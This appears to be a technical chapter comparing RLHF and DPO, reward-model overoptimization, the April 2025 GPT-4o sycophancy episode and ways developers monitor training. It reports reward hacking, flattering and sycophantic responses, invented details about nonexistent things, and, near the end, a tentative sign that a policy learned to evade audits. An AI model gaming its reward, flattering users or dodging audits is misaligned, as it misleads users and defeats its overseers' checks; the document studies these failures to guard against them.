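*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) disputes that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves when their labels come from a reward model fitted to the log. In principle, one could compute the best policy from that reward model without sampling.

Under some conditions, RLHF and DPO provably arrive at the same policy. Suppose the reward model can represent all the scores that the available policies imply through DPO's formula, and no others. Fitting the reward model to the log then selects the policy whose implied scores fit best, just as DPO does. The second stage of RLHF searches for the best policy under those scores, which is the same policy.

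The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the network can represent the best-fitting policy. It holds however poor the coverage is. Song and colleagues found a difference between the methods because they limited the size of the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied scores, so the two methods chose from different sets.

In practice a gap appeared even when Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same network as DPO and learned from the same log, with one extra layer to produce a score. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on these pairs with unchanged settings. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, averaged over three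 runs with GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the log | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the log, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on new pairs from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the log, then on new pairs from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The new pairs probably also had better winners than the log, since each winner was the best of 25. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the winner matters a great deal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh sampling. Still, the reward model that selected those winners was trained only on the log.

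Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only about half a point, which suggests that the gap does not arise just because additional samples make optimisation easier. The advantage of reward models also does not seem to come only from their ability to exploit a varied log. When the log contained only the starting model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, training on new pairs still raised the DPO policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They accept that DPO's weak control over distance from the reference model contributes to the gap, as Song and colleagues argued, but doubt that it explains all of it, because both versions here used the same penalty.

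The reward models, however, were better at predicting preferences in held-out comparisons. The 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implied scores. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found a consistent difference in the same direction for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The difference is puzzling because a reward model and a DPO model can start from the same network and learn from the same data.

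Swamy and colleagues argue that judging is often simpler than generating. Suppose a policy goes through the numbers 31, 27, 22, 14 and 9, taking or skipping each one, and succeeds if the numbers it takes add up to exactly 50. The scorer only has to add up the numbers taken and compare the total with 50. The policy has to know at each step whether the remaining numbers can still make up the difference. The only solution is 27, 14 and 9. If the target changes to 53, the only solution is 31 and 22, so changing one number in the scorer reverses all five of the best policy's choices. No known method quickly solves every problem of this kind when the list is long, but checking a solution remains easy.

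A learner could infer a simple scoring rule from fairly few comparisons and then compute the policy without any more judgements. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the comparisons. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are best under some simple scoring rule. This explanation assumes that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. Swamy and colleagues cite a good deal of earlier work suggesting that this is true.

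They looked for cases in which this explanation would fail:

- A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries. This suggests that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.
- With two-word summaries, generating should be about as simple as judging. DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and further training on new pairs raised it only to 23.2%.
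- With ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, judging becomes as hard as generating. A perfect scorer would have to store every human summary, and a policy with that list could simply copy from it. New pairs gave a score of 0.352, against 0.354 for DPO alone.

The explanation predicts the last two results, but so do other accounts. Coverage ratios can grow exponentially with length, so a log should cover two-word summaries much better than long ones. A reward model that never sees the human summaries may also be too inaccurate under ROUGE-L to improve anything.

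A more distinctive prediction is that the gap should vanish with an unlimited log, because enough comparisons would determine the complicated policy everywhere. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of their log, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full log is far too small to close the gap, which may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

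Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implied scores tend to generalise worse than those of a separate reward model, especially on unfamiliar data, but present evidence against the claim that this happens because generating is harder than judging. The two kinds of reward model can share their data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The researchers conclude that such seemingly minor design choices can substantially change how a reward model generalises. If so, a separate reward model could keep its advantage even on tasks where judging is no easier than generating.

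### When the right answer is out of reach

A network may also be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true scores or the best policy, however many comparisons it is trained on. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse how misspecification affects RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training. They judge policies by the KL-penalised objective J.

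| Reward model can represent the true scores | Policy model can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No, and both models allow the same scores | RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and the models allow different scores | Either can win |

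One of their examples shows how a restricted policy limits what DPO can achieve. Responses A and B each score 12 and C scores 0, the reference model gives all three equally often, and β = 1. The policy has only one adjustable number, x, which ranges from −4 to 4. The policy multiplies A's odds against C by e^(x/2) and divides B's odds against C by the same amount, so it cannot favour both A and B over C.

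For DPO, the comparisons of A with C pull x up, those of B with C pull it down equally hard, and those of A with B pull it towards zero. DPO therefore leaves x at zero and keeps the reference model, for which J is 8. RLHF has access to the true scores, and under those scores favouring one good response gives a higher J than favouring neither. It therefore sets x to 4, which gives A 87% of the time and C 12%, and raises J to 9.9. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO also stays at zero, even with a sampling rule designed to make its updates follow J.

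Online DPO helps if the scores are 24, 12 and 0 and the reward model has the same limitation as the policy. Trained on pairs from the reference model, DPO sets x to about 1.5, which produces A 59% of the time and gives a J of 15.6. RLHF gets the same result because its reward model contains the same compromise. Online DPO moves x to 4 and raises J to 20.3.

The difference comes from the comparisons of B with C, which hold x down because B is better than C. These comparisons make up a third of the informative pairs from the reference model but less than 2% of those from the policy with x = 4. As the policy improves, the learner no longer has to use its one adjustable number to rank poor responses that it seldom gives. This benefit requires new labels from the true judge, which Tang et al. and Swamy et al. did not have in their main experiments.

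Shi and colleagues also compare how much data the two methods need when both models can represent the right answer. To choose an early token well, a policy has to anticipate the tokens that may follow, so DPO has to learn a mixture of the scores and the reference model's habits. A simple scoring rule can become complicated in this form. In their two-token task, the score of the first token depends on only k of d features. The squared error in the scores is then at most of order

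k log d / n for a reward model, and at least of order d / n for DPO.

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the two rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n. This difference supports Swamy and colleagues' idea in one precisely defined case. But the better rate requires a search over sets of features, which is usually impractical when there are many. For a practical method, the bound is √(k log d / n). With a million comparisons, roughly where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply, this bound is 0.008, which is larger than d/n, at 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model could need far less data, but not that an efficient method achieves this.

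Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) were consistent with the theory. Shi and colleagues used another model as the true judge. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, but in that case it received its scores directly from the true judge, which no developer can arrange with human preferences. RLHF did worse when only the reward model was weak. In a separate test with logs of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models learned preferences better than DPO's implied scores did, particularly from the smaller logs.

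Existing evidence can often support more than one explanation. Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy model cannot represent the best policy and online DPO fails to fix the problem. Swamy and colleagues interpret the same result as showing that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as generating.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could use a simulated judge to label logs of 10,000, 100,000 and a million comparisons. For each log, they would train a DPO policy and a separate reward model. They would then train the starting model twice by reinforcement learning on its own samples, once with the reward model's scores and once with the scores implied by the DPO policy, using the same KL penalty throughout. They would repeat everything with half of the policy's layers frozen.

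The DPO policy is already the best policy under the implied scores, so if the run with those scores still produces a better policy, the improvement must come from on-policy training and not from a better judge. The next table gives the expected results, compared with DPO on the same log, if one cause accounts for most of the gap.

| Main cause | Training on implied scores | Training on the reward model's scores |
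|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling itself | Better than DPO | Better than DPO for every log size |
| Judging is simpler than generating | No better than DPO | Lead shrinks as the log grows |
| The policy model is too limited | No better than DPO | Lead persists in long logs with frozen layers, but not with the full network |

One existing result is relevant to the middle column. Swamy and colleagues sampled up to 25 summaries from a DPO policy and kept the one with the highest implied score. This raised the win rate, though choosing with a separate reward model raised it more. Keeping only the top summary has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, so the result is only weak evidence that a policy can improve without a better judge.

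## What it means for models trained on preferences

Overoptimization, like the news site's overuse of chess, results from distribution shift. As training moves the policy further from the log, the reward model's errors tend to grow. True quality starts to fall when these errors outweigh the real improvements. In language models, this happens gradually enough for researchers to plot.

### How quality rises and falls

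Measuring the whole curve with human judgements would take very many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to most of these. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimisation they used either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

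As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and is back to zero at about 148.

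Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers are better throughout the log, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, and training then lengthens answers well past the point where extra length helps. Random noise in the scores is a less likely cause, because in simple models it slows the improvement without reversing it.

Training on four times as many comparisons reduced overoptimization and gave a much better gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave the same score as one pass. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although this result may depend on the training settings.

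### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but policies trained with it overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven penalty strengths each. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the log. Larger models and those trained with IPO were less prone to overoptimization.

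The losses allow this because they depend on the ratio of two logged responses' probabilities but not on their sum, as in Song and colleagues' example. In a small simulated problem, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

This was hard to detect from the log. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor a policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to its win rate, so a developer who watches only these two numbers can't tell when to stop training.

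### Newer measurements

How far a policy can usefully move depends on the size of the log, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A log of n comparisons contains at most 2n responses, and even the best of them is unlikely to be many standard deviations above average. Separately, a policy within a KL distance K of the reference model can gain at most s√(2K). Together these limits give

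gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1%, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million, so a log 100 times as long raises it by only 37%. The useful KL distance rises from about 5 to about 10. Moving further than this cannot raise the limit, but it can expose more of the reward model's errors.

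To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log n). But they did not train a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't simply apply the same limit on K to reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that someone chose the pairs before learning anything about their quality, as with a fixed log, and doesn't show how much adaptive collection would help.

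Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in a reward model's score reflects better responses. They trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of similar size, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. With all scores in standard deviations, their measure is

1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

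By the end of training it ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, so about half of the apparent improvement was not real. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their KL penalty.

A model's behavior can change a lot while its score stays the same. In one test, the models were asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. In another, they were asked ordinary factual questions.

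| Policy | Proxy reward model | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The two reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out ones, at 79.8%, yet one led policies to make things up and the other led them to avoid answering. Held-out accuracy therefore does not show which of a reward model's errors a policy will exploit. More data reduced the problem. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 responses, the share of the apparent gain that was not real fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

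### What developers do

Developers often combine a fixed log with on-policy training. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents this in detail for the Allen Institute for AI's family of models, whose training data and code are public. The reasoning models first imitate worked answers, then train with DPO on a fixed log, and finally use reinforcement learning on their own responses.

The log covers about 200,000 prompts. For each one, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody judged the individual pairs, since the developers assumed the larger model's answer was better. They chose this method partly because few other open reasoning models were available to supply varied responses. Further imitation of the preferred responses had also stopped helping. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5,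 while DPO on the same responses paired with worse ones raised the score to 72.9.

In the on-policy stage, programs check mathematics, code and compliance with precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B scores chat responses from 0 to 1. In single runs, the average score was 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 with both. However, reinforcement learning required a lot of computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generating responses took about 14 times as much computation as training on them.

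*Olmo 3* also describes precautions against overoptimization. The developers tuned the size of the DPO log because performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of data. For the version without extended reasoning, they kept the two responses in each chat pair within 100 tokens of each other in length, since both the larger model and the GPT judge used for some pairs tended to favour long answers. In reinforcement learning, they dropped the KL penalty to allow larger updates and report that this did not cause overoptimization. But training only on instruction-following prompts raised instruction-following scores while lowering chat scores, which they prevented by mixing several kinds of task.

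OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with on-policy samples, in which the model writes new responses and several reward signals score them. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's published guidelines and whether users like the response. OpenAI says it uses so many because broader signals produce better models, though each "has its quirks".

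A third practice is to collect new human preferences on the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this as widespread in industry. It is meant to correct the reward model on high-scoring responses, which are rare in early logs. They simulated four rounds with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The gap between the fitted reward model's scores and the larger model's scores narrowed, but gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model each round.

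Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add bd log k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at a KL divergence of 20 from 1.8 to 4.3. They assumed that each round continues from the previous policy, but in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, policies trained this way often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. A policy can remain overoptimized even after new labels correct the reward model.

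### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

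Before release, standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call", added sycophancy tests, and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when the A/B results look good.

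The A/B test missed the problem even though real users were reacting to the new model's own responses, so stale data can't explain the failure. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgement that the new reward signal used, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures it.

### What a log of ratings could have shown

Analysts could have learned from a log of ratings that users tend to reward flattery. Suppose 5% of the old model's responses were flattering, and users approved of 70% of these and 60% of the rest. With 2,000 ratings for each kind of response, analysts could have measured this 10-point difference to within about 3 points. They could also have fitted a reward model to the ratings and tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one frank and one flattering.

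The effect on the trained model would have been much harder to predict. The two approval rates correspond to a score advantage of 0.44 for flattery, which multiplies the odds of flattery by about 83 when β = 0.1. The next table shows what happens if another reward signal favours frank answers.

| Advantage of frank answers under the other signal | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% |
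| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0 | 81% |

Halving the other signal makes flattery five times as common, even though the ratings are the same in every row. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how changes that look harmless separately can cause harm when combined. The developers would have had to test all the signals together to foresee this, because the log of ratings covers only one of them.

Some harms would have been missing from the log. If the old model seldom encouraged impulsive decisions, its log would contain few ratings of such responses. People also rate a response before they see the results of following its advice, and a user who is pleased by bad advice has little reason to press thumbs-down. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Reweighting the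 old ratings to estimate the new model's approval rate would not have helped, because even an accurate estimate would probably have been high and supported the release, as the A/B test did.

### Risks on each side

Fixed logs can easily miss rare, dangerous situations. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular dangerous request, a random log of 50,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example. On-policy sampling has the same weakness if it uses the same prompts, because it changes only the responses. Developers therefore have to look for such prompts or write them. In the DPO data for the version of Olmo 3 without extended reasoning, about a tenth of the prompts come from three safety-focused collections. Fixed logs are well suited to training on these prompts because people can check every pair beforehand.

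A log can't contain behavior that appears only after a model is trained on it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. As the title indicates, the preference data were neutral, so searching the pairs for obvious flattery might have found nothing. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the pairs labelled by model size.

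The problem also persisted through the on-policy stage. This is not surprising, because new samples correct a fault only if their labels take it into account, and a program that checks answers to mathematics problems doesn't penalise a model for endorsing a user's mistaken belief about something else.

On-policy training can make problems worse when the reward model is flawed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. A policy that samples its own responses will eventually apologise, receive a high score and apologise more often. Generating more responses does not correct the error, because the same reward model scores them. Wang and colleagues' policies that stopped answering factual questions probably developed in a similar way.

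Better labels can interrupt this loop. Wang and colleagues tested random audits, which replaced the proxy score of some responses with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had badly overrated them. Auditing 20% of responses raised the win rate against the starting model from 66.6% to 71.4%. Auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%, partly because a few huge penalties made the updates erratic. However, the auditor was another reward model. People spending a minute on each response would need about 1,000 hours to audit 20% of such a run, even though the models were small.

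On-policy training is therefore safest where a program can check everything that matters, as it nearly can in school mathematics. For open-ended advice, it seems better to train on a carefully checked log and then do a short on-policy run with fresh human labels. Neither source of data helps if the labelers are mistaken.

### What a developer can measure

The KL divergence from the reference model is the easiest quantity to monitor, because a developer can estimate it from the policy's own responses without any labels. The developer has to use earlier runs with the same method to decide what distance is worrying, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ so much. The KL divergence can also stay low despite a few extreme responses, to which the chi-squared divergence is more sensitive. If other models generated the logged responses, as with Olmo 3, a policy close to its reference model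 may still be far from the log. The developer then needs to compare the policy's responses with the logged ones directly.

Disagreement among reward models can help identify which responses to check. Wang and colleagues audited responses that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Their threshold selected 5% of responses before training but 8.2% during it. An increase like this is a warning that the policy is producing responses unlike those the reward models were trained on. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, because reward models can miss the same errors. Both models in the audit scored responses that repeated a user's wrong answer about the same as responses that did not.

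Disagreement also works poorly as a training target. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower of two reward models' scores, the win rate was 61.4%, below the 66.6% they got with no safeguard. They also found slightly more responses than expected just below the audit threshold. Because this is a tentative sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits, some checks should be random.

The policy's hidden states (the network's internal activations) may eventually provide another signal of overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found clear differences between the hidden states of overoptimized and normal responses, but it compared groups of only eight responses, and the overoptimized ones were already known.

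None of these measurements replaces human judgement of the model's current outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough. With 400 random comparisons between the current policy and the starting model, a developer can estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the reward model predicts an 80% win rate on the same pairs but people choose the current policy's response only 60% of the time, much of the apparent gain is not real. Wolf and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores can be distributed differently even when their averages are close, so the checks should include the highest-scoring responses.

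Random checks can easily miss rare faults. A sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs 1% of the time, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses requires a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. Targeted questions, such as those about nonexistent companies, are more efficient. The checkers should also judge something other than what the policy was trained to maximise. If a model was rewarded for pleasing its users, they should check whether its claims are true and its advice is sound.
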